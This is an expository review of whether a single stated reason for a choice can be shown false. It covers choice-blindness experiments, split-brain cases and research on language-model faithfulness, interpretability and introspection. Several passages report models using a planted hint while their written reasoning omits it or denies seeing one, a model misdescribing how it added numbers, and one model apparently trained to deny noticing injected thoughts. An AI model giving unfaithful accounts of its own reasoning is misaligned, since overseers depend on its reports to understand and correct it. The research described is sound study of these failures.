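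### Strategies behind a political average

Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, studied how individual ways of choosing combine into an average. In the first of two experiments, 1,964 Americans made 30 choices between immigrants to admit, 30 between candidates in a Senate primary, and 30 between climate policies. Political scientists usually summarise such data by the average effect of each attribute. Banavar and Bansak instead estimated whether each person weighed all the attributes, counted the points in favour of each option, went by the most important attribute on which the options differed, or guessed.

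The most common strategy was to choose based on the most important attribute. 54% of people used it when the two options differed on every attribute, and 45% did when the options could be the same on some. Between two thirds and three quarters of people switched strategies when the subject changed, for example from immigrants to climate policy.

Averages can conceal this variety. Americans in such experiments on average prefer refugees to economic migrants, and skilled immigrants to unskilled ones. Here are two invented populations that would both produce this result:

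| Choice | Half look only at refugee status, half only at skills | Everyone weighs both equally and tosses a mental coin if they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled refugee or unskilled economic migrant | 100% choose the refugee | 100% choose the refugee |
| Unskilled refugee or skilled economic migrant | 50% choose the refugee | 50% choose the refugee |

Nobody could tell these populations apart from one choice per person, but it would be easy with ten choices of the second kind from each, because everyone in the first population would pick the same side all ten times. Someone in the first population who says "I chose her because she is a refugee" may be exactly right, while someone in the second who says it about the same choice is giving a reason for a random choice. Banavar and Bansak think their data favour something like the first population, in which some people go by humanitarian need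 and others by skills.

The fitted weights for the most important attributes fell into distinct clusters, with some people giving an attribute great weight and others almost none. The participants' own ratings of the attributes did not divide as sharply. Banavar and Bansak take this as a sign that people struggle to say how they combine several considerations. People may also be reluctant to give a zero to something they think ought to count.

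Their model can't always distinguish a voter who considers several attributes from one who considers only one. Suppose a voter gives refugee status a weight of 0.6 and all the other attributes together 0.4. When the two immigrants differ on every attribute, refugee status always determines her choice, so she chooses the same way as someone who considers only refugee status. If she says she considered everything, her choices can't prove her wrong. In simulations, the model assigned people like her to the single-attribute strategy with high confidence.

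People whom the model assigned to simpler strategies answered faster. When the two options could tie on some attributes, only those who seemed to go by the most important attribute slowed down measurably, as expected if they had to move on to the next attribute whenever there was a tie. These response times suggest that many of them really did look at few attributes, but don't show which people did.

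### From a policy to a single choice

Fitted weights are estimates of what a person did, not direct observations. The models in these studies generally assume that each attribute counts separately, but MacCoun found that attractiveness affected liking more when the fictional person was a woman. He also wondered whether his students had been matching descriptions to types, such as a librarian, instead of weighing traits. Researchers have given language models known sets of weights, but nobody can do this with a person, so a person's report is always judged against an estimate.

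Morris and colleagues argue that a poor model adds noise and so makes people look less accurate than they are. That is true of random errors, but the questionnaire offered participants the same attributes and shortcuts as the model, so someone who had chosen by imagining a Sunday morning in each home could not report it there. Participants first described their choices in their own words. These descriptions are the closest thing in the study to ordinary stated reasons, but the article does not analyse them.

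The method also assumes that people stay the same from one trial to the next, which is Holland's stability assumption. If a renter chose by size for the first 50 choices and by the kitchen for the last 50, the model might give the two attributes similar weights. If she then reported caring about both equally, she would be scored as accurate, even though this was not true of any choice she made. Morris and colleagues checked for changes in participants' weights and found no strong sign of them. Repetition may still have made people's choices more consistent and easier to describe than they would be on a single occasion. By the sixtieth pair of homes, many people have probably settled on a rule, which is much easier to report than a first impression. In Banavar and Bansak's second experiment, having to rate the options as well as choose between them made people less likely to choose by a single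 attribute.

Even a person whose weights never change can make a choice because of something other than what she weights most. The renter who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20 is choosing between two homes. Home C scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen, and home D scores 0.6 and 0.3. She takes C, which has the higher weighted score (0.555 to 0.510), and says she chose it for the kitchen. She is right, because with equal kitchens she would have taken D. Someone who knew only that size matters almost four times as much to her might accuse her of making the reason up.

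In this example, the weights and the details of the two homes are enough to confirm her reason, but only if she applied her usual weights on that occasion. An attribute with a small weight decides a choice only when the options are otherwise close, and in close choices a moment's inattention could just as easily have decided the outcome. The model is therefore least reliable for confirming a reason like hers in the cases where that reason could be correct.

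None of these studies tested such a reason directly. Morris and colleagues asked for weights once, after all 100 choices, and Cash and Oppenheimer did the same after 14. White asked some participants about each judgement right after they made it, but scored their answers against effects averaged over all 32 judgements.

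## Can one person's explanation of one choice be shown to be false?

To check one reason for one choice, an experimenter needs to know something about that choice that the speaker doesn't. With a language model, the experimenter can edit the model's answer before asking for a reason. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden had people choose one of two photographs, used a card trick to hand them the other one, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice, and explained a choice they had not made. The psychologists called this choice blindness.

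### The trick

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, the experimenter held up both and the participant pointed at the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. In six rounds, the participant had to pick it up and say why they had chosen it.

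In three of those six rounds, the experimenter had hidden a copy of each photograph behind the other. When the participant chose one, he slid her the card hidden behind it and covered the original with his sleeve, so about two seconds after choosing she was looking at the face she had turned down.

Two people who saw through a clumsy performance of the trick were excluded, leaving 354 swaps. Participants immediately objected to 46 of them, or 13%. Afterwards, the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, described the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something pick out the swapped faces. Even counting people who also picked out some wrong faces, participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. Similarity between the two faces made no difference to detection. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most people would have caught the swaps if told to watch for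 them, so the low figure applies to people with no reason to be suspicious.

### What a swap can refute

Johansson and colleagues point out that classic experiments could reveal mismatches between choices and explanations in the responses of groups, "but not for each of the individuals at hand". Nisbett and Wilson would have had to show that position affected a particular shopper's choice of stockings before they could call her explanation false. The card trick does not require this step because the experimenter saw which face the participant pointed at.

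How much the swap proves depends on what she says next. Suppose she chose a smiling blonde and received a solemn woman with dark hair:

| Her explanation | What the experimenter can conclude |
|---|---|
| "I liked her dark hair" | False, because the woman she chose was blonde |
| "I liked her smile" | She is describing the woman she chose, but the smile may not be why she chose her |
| "She has nice eyes" | Nothing, if both women have nice eyes |
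| "I don't know" | Nothing, because she has given no reason |

These experiments come closest to refuting a single stated reason with the first explanation. The evidence against it doesn't depend on an average, a fitted model or an assumption about what she would have done otherwise. The explanation could still be true only if she misperceived the face when she chose it, which is unlikely for hair colour but easier to imagine for the shape of a nose. Johansson and colleagues counted a report as referring to only one of the faces if all three of their independent raters agreed.

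A reason that is wrong about one choice can still be right about the person's general taste. In one example, a participant who chose a dark-haired woman says, "I chose her because I love blondes." Perhaps he does love blondes, and hair colour would have a large weight in a study of a hundred of his choices.

The swap can prove a reason false but not true, so Johansson and colleagues go too far when they call the second explanation an unquestionable case of truthful reporting. A participant who mentions the smile in a picture that is no longer in front of her has certainly remembered the right face, but she may have chosen that face for the hair and also remembered the smile.

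Many reports resembled the third explanation, and some that sound specific are no easier to check. One participant, holding a swapped photograph, said that the woman looked kind and was like a good friend. No rater could know whether the other woman was like that friend too. Johansson and colleagues treat very emotional or detailed reports as likely confabulations, sincere explanations that the speaker has made up without realising it. They may be right, but a report's wording alone can't show that it is a confabulation.

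A false account of a choice can also become a true account of what the person likes now. Johansson et al. (2013) had people choose again between the same faces after a round with swaps. They chose the faces they had originally rejected more often than before, and also found them more attractive when rating each face separately. Someone who pointed at a blonde woman's photo, was handed a dark-haired woman's instead, and praised the dark hair may have started to like it, but it can't be why she pointed at the blonde.

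### From swapped choices to ordinary ones

People rarely have to explain choices they didn't make, so the more interesting question is whether they also make up reasons for choices they did make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked for an answer in the wording of people's reports. Eighty participants each explained six choices, three of which had been swapped, giving 480 reports. Participants noticed 27.5% of the swaps. Excluding those reports and another 23 lost to faulty recordings and similar problems left 228 reports on ordinary choices and 163 on swapped ones.

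The researchers had expected huge differences between the two sets of reports. They counted features such as hedges ("perhaps", "I think"), pauses, laughter, pronouns and long words, and found almost no differences. When the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, their reports on ordinary choices contained slightly more nouns (8.9% of words against 7.8%) and more positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%). With more than 30 measures, one or two differences of this size would probably turn up by chance, and neither appeared in the reports from the first study. The method could detect differences, since it found more than twenty between men and women.

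In 2005, Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility, as a "radical reading" of their results, that people always make up the reasons they give. The argument is that people sound the same when they must be making up a reason as when they might be remembering one. But the swap gives no evidence about whether any particular ordinary report is false. The argument depends on the similarity between two sets of reports, so it is again an inference from groups.

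Similarity between two sets of reports is weak evidence that they are equally accurate. Johansson and colleagues themselves cite research on lying in which untrained listeners did no better than chance at telling lies from true statements, and specialised software was right only 60% to 65% of the time. If lies and true statements are this hard to tell apart, two sets of reports can sound alike even if one is mostly true and the other mostly false.

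The two sets of reports also weren't quite comparable. The researchers removed the swapped choices that people had noticed, but couldn't remove the ordinary choices on which people would have noticed a swap. If people would also have noticed a swap on 27.5% of the ordinary choices, about 63 of the 228 ordinary reports came from people who remembered the face well enough to object to the wrong one. Those people may have remembered their reasons better too, but the other 165 reports would dilute any difference in how they spoke.

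Even if all participants find their reasons by looking at the photograph in their hand, those holding the right photograph may still explain their choice correctly. They can see the features of the woman they chose, and may well name the one that attracted them. Similarly, someone who reads the time from a wall clock will get it wrong if a prankster has moved the hands, but not on other days. The experimenter never finds out what a participant given the wrong photograph would have said about the same choice with the right one.

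### Moore and Haggard's objections

In a commentary on Johansson and colleagues, the neuroscientists James Moore and Patrick Haggard accept that the participants made up explanations. They also think the similarity of the reports implies that the same processes may produce explanations of real choices. But they doubt that this applies to everything people report about their actions.

Moore and Haggard's main counterexample is the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's own movements. In a 1991 study, surgeons passed a weak current through a region of patients' brains that helps prepare movements, and the patients reported an urge to make a particular movement. With a stronger current, they made that movement. If people worked out what they had intended only after seeing themselves move, they should not have felt the urge first. Moore and Haggard conclude that people usually have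 real information about what they are doing, and are mistaken only when someone makes the situation ambiguous or the brain is damaged.

This doesn't help much with stated reasons, as they more or less admit. In their view, people know directly that they are acting, but work out why in the same way they would work out why a tree fell down. The patients felt and could report an urge to move, but that doesn't show they could have said where it came from.

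Moore and Haggard have two more practical objections. Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, so accepting the wrong card and finding a reason for it may be easier than insisting that there was a mistake. They suggest testing moral decisions instead. Participants may also have noticed that something was wrong and been reluctant to tell the experimenter.

In their reply, the Lund researchers say their results suggest only that people sometimes make up reasons for some kinds of decision, not that introspection in general is confabulation. They say they would have preferred to find clear differences between the reports, because they could then have begun to work out what distinguishes a truthful explanation from an invented one.

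In a supermarket experiment, shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The experimenters then secretly gave them the other to sample while they explained their choice. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and less than half even when the jams were cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit. The effect is therefore not confined to faces, though choosing a jam is not a moral question. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (2013), studies up to then had consistently found that only 20% to 35% of participants noticed the manipulation.

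The researchers had by then tested almost 500 people, and many were astonished to hear about the swaps, which suggests they hadn't just been reluctant to speak up. In the first study, 84% of those who had reported nothing said they would have noticed such a trick, an odd claim to make if they had noticed one and kept quiet. This is good evidence that many people were fooled, but it doesn't establish that any particular person was, because someone who kept quiet out of politeness might have continued to do so when questioned further.

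Later work suggests that more people notice the swaps than say so at the time. A replication in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had 32 people explain their choices by typing. They objected at once to 27 of 160 swaps, or 16.9%, close to the figure from Lund. Twelve people objected at least once during the task, and another 12 mentioned a problem when asked afterwards, so three quarters had noticed something.

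These two percentages aren't directly comparable, however, because the 16.9% is a share of swaps and the 75% is a share of people, each of whom had five chances to notice. In one of the Lund group's earlier experiments, also with five swaps per person, participants noticed 32% of the swaps, but 13 of the 22 (59%) noticed at least one. The Singapore result is therefore less of a contradiction than it looks.

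Grassi et al. (2025) go further in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, using behaviour and pupil measurements to argue that many participants notice the swap. They distinguish detecting the wrong outcome from reporting it, and suggest that people with only a weak memory of their choice may accept the new card and give reasons for it.

If a participant noticed the swap and played along, "I liked her dark hair" is still a false explanation of her choice. But she said it to be polite and was not mistaken, so it isn't evidence of how well she knows her own mind. The card trick can therefore prove that a statement is false more easily than it can prove that the person who made it was mistaken.

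A person's objection can also be wrong. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that when people got the outcome they wanted by making the wrong movement, they rejected that outcome with great confidence. People's sense of what they chose apparently depends partly on how their hand moved.

### Better questions

In the Lund experiments, people were shown a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tested whether people would do better with expert help. Thirty French students chose between the photographs from the second Lund study, taking as long as they liked. Each student was due to receive three swapped cards. For two of these cards, the experimenter asked the student to look at the picture carefully and say why they had chosen it.

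For the third, the card stayed face down during an interview of 17 to 45 minutes. The interviewer first asked the student to return in his mind to the moment of choosing, and to hear the question and see the faces again. She then asked how he had chosen, including what he had looked at first and what had happened just before he pointed. She never asked why, because Petitmengin and colleagues think that this question leads people to offer justifications instead of describing what happened. He turned over the card only after the interview.

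| | After the long interview (25 swaps) | After the usual question (48 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed at once | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| Identified later | 12 (48%) | 11 (23%) |
| Never noticed | 5 (20%) | 32 (67%) |

Overall, the students noticed 80% of the swaps after the long interview, despite having waited far longer to see the card, and 33% after the usual question. (The paper gives slightly different totals elsewhere.) The difference suggests that many people in the original experiments still had a usable memory of the face but didn't consult it.

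The 80% is probably too high. Seventeen of the 25 students said nothing when they turned over the card, even though they had spent about half an hour recalling the right face. Most of the successes came at the end of the session, some after the experimenter had explained that some cards were swapped and asked which ones. Students could answer by saying, for example, "This was when you asked me a lot of questions". Anyone looking for a suspicious moment might have guessed the one card that had stayed face down for half an hour.

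The interviewer also knew which cards had been swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues checked that the interviewers gave no hints about the faces, and argue that the method requires an interviewer to want the student to remember. The question after the long interview was also different. The interviewer invited the student to add anything he remembered on seeing the picture, whereas the usual request to say why he had chosen it implies that he had. And since the paper describes long interviews only for swapped cards, it doesn't show how often someone would have rejected the right card after one.

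Even if the interviews worked as well as Petitmengin and colleagues believe, the improvement was in people's memory of a face. The researchers attribute the better detection to the repeated requests to picture the face. They conclude that the students' descriptions of how they chose were also reliable, but this doesn't follow. A shopper could remember all four pairs of stockings, and the order in which she handled them, without knowing that the order had affected her choice.

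Some students said they had compared the two faces feature by feature or mentally overlaid them. Others had imagined meeting each woman and chosen the one they would rather talk to. Most of those who never noticed the swap had chosen by feeling in this way. Missing the swap doesn't show that a student didn't know why she chose, because someone who chooses by feeling may remember little of the face and still know perfectly well that she chose the woman who seemed friendlier.

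Petitmengin and colleagues also mention a way to test part of these accounts. If a student says he started with the picture on the left, a recording of his eye movements can show whether he did. This test could confirm or refute that part of one person's report on a single occasion, without deceiving anyone. However, it would show only where he looked, not whether what he saw there determined his choice.

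### Two cords and two hemispheres

In Maier's experiment with two hanging cords, as Nisbett and Wilson retell it, people credited a useless hint, a twirling weight, instead of the swinging cord. This may not show that any particular person was wrong, because Maier knew the twirling weight was useless only from its failure to help people solve the problem. A hint that doesn't help people in general might still help one of them, or help in combination with a second hint. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging, and the twirling weight showed people a weight on a cord. Someone who saw the twirling weight first and the swinging cord later may have used both, and would then have been partly right.

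The evidence that the swinging cord mattered is much better, even for a single person. People had been stuck for several minutes, and typically found the answer within 45 seconds of seeing the cord move. As with Holland's light switch, what happened just before the hint is a fair guide to what would have happened without it. Suppose that only 5% of equally stuck people would have found the solution in the next 45 seconds anyway, and that 80% found it after the hint. Then at least about 94% of those solutions depended on the hint. A person who denied that it had helped would almost certainly be wrong, though the experimenter couldn't identify the few who were right.

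One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, said he had thought of swinging across a river and pictured monkeys swinging from trees, and that the solution had come to him at the same moment. He may have reported his thoughts correctly, and the moving cord could still have made him think of the monkeys.

Experiments on split-brain patients leave less doubt about what caused a person's action. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech, while the right half receives whatever appears to the left of the point a person is looking at. An experimenter can therefore flash the word "walk" to the right half alone. In a typical case, the patient gets up and, when asked why, says he is going to get a drink.

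The experimenter knows what the instruction was and that the half of the brain that answers the question never received it. With the swapped photographs, the experimenter can rule out dark hair as the reason but doesn't know the real one. Coincidence is an implausible explanation for the patient's behavior if he was sitting quietly until the word appeared and reacts the same way to other instructions, though it remains possible that he was thirsty and about to get up anyway.

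The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga has proposed that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter" that tries to make sense of events, even if it gets the reasons wrong. NEJM Clinician, reporting on the first Lund study, discusses the swapped faces alongside this hypothesis. The two are consistent. Split-brain patients can give a fluent and sincere reason without any access to the real one, and the swapped photographs show that people with intact brains can also explain a choice they did not make.

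However, the surgery cut the connection through which the instruction would normally have reached the speaking half, so the patient's mistake doesn't show how often people make up reasons when that connection is intact. Moore and Haggard make a similar point about brain damage in general, and cite the view that if experimenters have to work so hard to make people's sense of their own actions fail, that sense must normally be quite reliable.

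Even a patient's odd explanation can be right. Moore and Haggard describe a man with frontal lobe damage who tended to use any object within reach without intending to. During a test, he picked up an apple and a knife, peeled the apple and ate it, although he had just finished a meal and thought the apple belonged to the examiner. Asked why he was eating it, he said, "Because it is here". Moore and Haggard present this as a rationalisation after the fact, but a neurologist would give roughly the same explanation.

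## What does changing one thing in a single run of a language model establish?

An experimenter can restart a language model from the same point as often as they like, so they can find out what it would have answered without a cue and compare that with the reason it gives. The experimenter can't do this with a student who has learned the word pair "ocean–moon", because he can't go back and name a detergent as if he had never seen the pair.

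A language model is a program that continues the text a user gives it, which is called the prompt. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's results. The numbers that the layers produce are the model's internal activations. They depend on the prompt and on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that its developers adjust in training and then leave fixed.

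The final layer gives every possible next token a probability. Normally the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. It can also take the most probable token every time, which engineers call setting the temperature to zero. With this deterministic decoding, the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

### Two runs of one question

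Holland's before-and-after comparison requires that the timing of a question makes no difference and that answering once doesn't affect the next answer. People rarely meet these conditions, but a model with fixed parameters does, because it keeps nothing from one run to the next unless someone puts it in the prompt. An experimenter can ask a question with and without a cue and see both potential outcomes. The difference between them is the cue's individual effect on that answer, which doesn't have to be estimated. In a per-instance intervention like this one, the experimenter changes one part of the input or internal state in a single case and compares the result with the unchanged run.

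*LIBERTy* (2026) points out that if a model writes a story by sampling tokens at random, changing one concept in the prompt often leads to an entirely new story. Comparing the two stories then doesn't show which differences came from the change and which came from the random sampling.

Commercial services aren't perfectly repeatable even without random draws, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change how it does the arithmetic. In a test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B produced the same output for one prompt when it was processed alone and in groups of 32 and 128, but in a group of 8 the output differed from the 58th token onward. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats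 exact repeatability as an engineering problem that developers can solve. In the meantime, an experimenter can run the model alone and check that the unchanged prompt keeps giving the same answer.

In an invented example, a language model receives the prompt "The blue book is to the right of the red book. The green book is to the right of the blue book. Which book is in the middle?"

| | Without the cue | With the cue |
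|---|---|---|
| Added sentence | None | "An expert concluded that the answer is green." |
| Answer | Blue | Green |
| Stated reason | "It has a book on each side." | "It is to the right of the red book." |

The added sentence changed this answer from blue to green. That conclusion doesn't depend on a comparison group, a fitted model or an assumption of monotonicity. But it doesn't show which feature of the sentence mattered, since the sentence mentioned both an expert and green. Another run with "a child" in place of "an expert" could separate their effects.

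Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, did this with 2,116 multiple-choice questions from a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The models answered each question once as written and once with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three small models, the added sentence raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%. Some of that 22% came from the models' preference for options early in the list, a little like the shoppers' preference for stockings on the right.

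After the model answered, the prompt continued with "Why did you choose (X)? Because" and the model completed the sentence. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert, and in the fourth, 6.4% did. These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary prompts, because Eftekharizadeh chose the expert sentence from several candidates for its strong effect, the largest among them. Nisbett and Wilson had also looked for situations in which their participants would fail.

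Group totals alone would only let us calculate limits. A rise from 22% to 90% puts the probability of necessity between about 0.76 and 0.87, but doesn't identify any answer that needed the cue. An experimenter with paired runs can count the answers that changed and identify each one.

### Hints that models don't mention

Paired prompts became a common test of language models after Miles Turpin and colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* in 2023. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they added text suggesting a particular answer. The text significantly shifted the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention it. Later researchers found the same in reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. Some of these models used a hint in the question but wrote that they saw none, which is closer to the shoppers' denial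 than to an omission.

A model writes workings of this kind before its answer, and they can affect the answer because they are part of the text it produces the answer from. The stated reasons in Eftekharizadeh's experiment came after the answer, so they couldn't have affected it, just as a shopper's reply to the interviewer couldn't have affected her choice.

Researchers use the word faithfulness for how well a model's stated reason matches what influenced its answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the paired test to measure this. The experimenter inserts something into the prompt, then checks whether the decision changed and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. An explanation passes if both happened or neither did.

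The same paper calls the result a noisy signal for any single example. One reason is that a model can mention something without crediting it for the answer. A model that writes "the expert is mistaken" and keeps its original answer would fail the test, even though it described the situation accurately. A model that was swayed by the expert could pass by mentioning the expert in passing while crediting something else. We can therefore know the individual effect exactly and still have only a rough judgment of the explanation.

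### Changing activations and tracing an answer

Editing a prompt can show that a sentence mattered, but not how the model got from the sentence to its answer. To study that, researchers examine the model's activations and change some of them. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy some activations from one run into the other. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, give the example of a model completing "Paris is the capital of". If activations from "Rome is the capital of" change its answer from France to Italy, the copied activations carried information about the city. Researchers can also add a pattern of activations to a run, which they call steering or injection.

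Individual activations are hard to interpret because a single unit in the network often plays a part in several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model that substitutes more interpretable units, called features, for part of the original. They can then trace which features led to which others as the model produced a single answer.

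Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The trace suggested that features for Dallas had activated features for Texas, and that these had combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

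They also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which gave a result near 92. Another path found only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together the two gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. They had traced the answer in that same conversation and found the same features as when they gave the model only the sum, so the wording of the question hadn't made the model switch methods.

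This comes closer to refuting a stated reason than an omitted cue does, because the model described specific steps and the researchers found others. Part of the description fits the trace, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But the researchers did not find a carried 1, or a stage at which the model finished the ones and moved on to the tens. Their explanation is that the model learned to add in one way and learned to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training texts. Nisbett and Wilson thought something similar of their participants, who seemed to explain themselves with theories picked up from the people around them.

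However, the trace is weaker evidence than a pair of runs. It describes the replacement model, which reproduces the original imperfectly, and it takes as given how the model moves information between words. Lindsey and colleagues say their traces gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A carried 1 could in principle have been present in the part they could not interpret.

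They did test the table of last digits by intervention, but in a different text. The same features were active when the model predicted the year of a journal article from its volume number. Replacing the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected. Other models don't seem to use the schoolbook method either. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Llama 3.1 8B adds using circular representations of numbers, much as a person could add six months to August by finding the opposite month on a round calendar.

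### Injected thoughts

Besides tracing what happened inside a model, researchers can put something there and ask the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in 2025) took this approach. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represented dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

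Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective strength and layer. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before writing the concept word, so that it couldn't have worked out the concept from its own text. None of Anthropic's publicly released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection.

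The true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. If half the trials had an injection, at least 87% of the model's claims to have noticed one would be right. The experimenter would learn very little from a denial, because the model missed most of the injections.

In this test, the experimenter knows the truth about an internal state in each run, but not about why the model chose something. Lindsey also warns that only the detection and the name of the concept are verifiable. The model often added that the thought felt intense or out of place, but it may have made this up.

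A second experiment tests something closer to a stated reason. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model typically said it was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, the model often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for having thought of it. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect, and injecting bread after the typed word did not make the model accept it.

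As with the swapped photographs, the experimenter knows that the speaker didn't make the choice it is explaining. Lindsey wrote "bread", so any explanation of why the model wrote it is false. But the model was right that something like the concept of bread had been active before the word appeared, and its answer depended on that concept being active. Its mistake was to say that the concept had produced the word.

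Several teams have repeated the first experiment with models that anyone can download. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that a Qwen model and a Llama model detected many injections and gave no false alarms in 30 and 50 trials, but often named the wrong concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that detecting an injection and naming the concept rely on largely separate parts of the network, which helps explain these errors. So even when a model correctly reports that something influenced it, its description of the influence may be unreliable.

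Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), information about the injection was clearest in the middle layers of a Qwen model and faded in the last layers, before the model answered. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that suppressing the activations behind refusals raised the detection rate of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. The paper suggests that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. In Wright and Rip's experiment on choosing colleges, people also seemed to know more about their reasons than they were willing to say.

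Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models were detecting injections. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had done well on the original test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, they still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only notice that something is unusual.

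*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable. It stresses that an injection leaves the visible text unchanged, so its influence on the report has to pass through the model's internal state. Both sides can be right. The injection caused the report in those runs, but that doesn't mean the model recognised it as an injection, because other things might trigger the same report.

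### Models trained to explain themselves

The models in these experiments had no special training in describing themselves. Models with such training do much better, though the studies differ in how much the researchers know about a single answer.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models attribute weights of the kind that Morris and colleagues had estimated for people choosing homes. (Adam Morris worked on both studies.) They invented 100 characters and gave each one five random weights, from −100 to 100, that determined its choices between two options of the same kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices, used these to estimate the weights the models had learned,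 and asked the models for their weights in separate conversations.

| Correlation of reported with estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained to report weights, tested on other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters without taught weights, before training to report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters without taught weights, after training to report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

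Versions of the models that had not been trained on the choices gave answers that hardly correlated with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense can't explain the results in the first row. But a correlation of 0.75 doesn't require precise knowledge of the weights. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, answers that correctly gave only whether each attribute counted for or against an option would reach about 0.87.

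In this study, the truth is known only for a policy. The researchers chose the weights, but the models did not learn them perfectly, so the researchers had to estimate the learned weights from many choices, just as with people. They also asked the models to report weights without making the choice in question. The models ran at temperature zero throughout, so the researchers could have tested individual choices by changing one attribute at a time, but they were studying a different question.

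Li and colleagues tested explanations of individual answers. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and ran each question again without the hint. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether and how removing the hint would change the answer. They did the same for activation patching, where the copy had to predict how replacing certain activations would affect an answer. For every question, the second run showed what the correct prediction was.

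| Model giving the explanation | Removing a hint, fully correct | Replacing activations, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Llama serves as an outside observer, and the comparison is fairer than Nisbett and Wilson's because Llama had the same training as Qwen. Llama's score of 58.1% shows how much an outsider can learn about which hints work. Qwen's extra 25 points suggest that it had some advantage in explaining itself. The untrained model's low scores are less informative, since it may have failed partly because it didn't know what form of answer the researchers wanted. However, it predicted a change for only 8.6% of the questions, when about half of the answers changed.

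Strictly speaking, the trained copy was explaining the original model and not itself, because training had changed it. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used this difference by training models on explanations of the original's answers while keeping their other behaviour close to the original's. Some answers changed anyway, so some explanations in the training data were right about the original but wrong about the trained model. On new questions where the two models differed, the trained model's explanation matched its own behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of people in online stories, and 63% for refusals of users' requests. For refusals, the researchers judged behaviour from freely written replies, which makes the truth about a single answer less certain.

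This is a better result than Li and colleagues', because a model that merely repeated what it had learned about the original would have matched the training data. Guo and colleagues also replaced activations at many points in the network, and found that the points that shifted the answer most also shifted the explanation most (a correlation of 0.89). However, each data point in that correlation is an average over many pairs of prompts. As with Nisbett and Bellows's averages, the correlation could be high even if the answer and the explanation did not shift together in particular cases.

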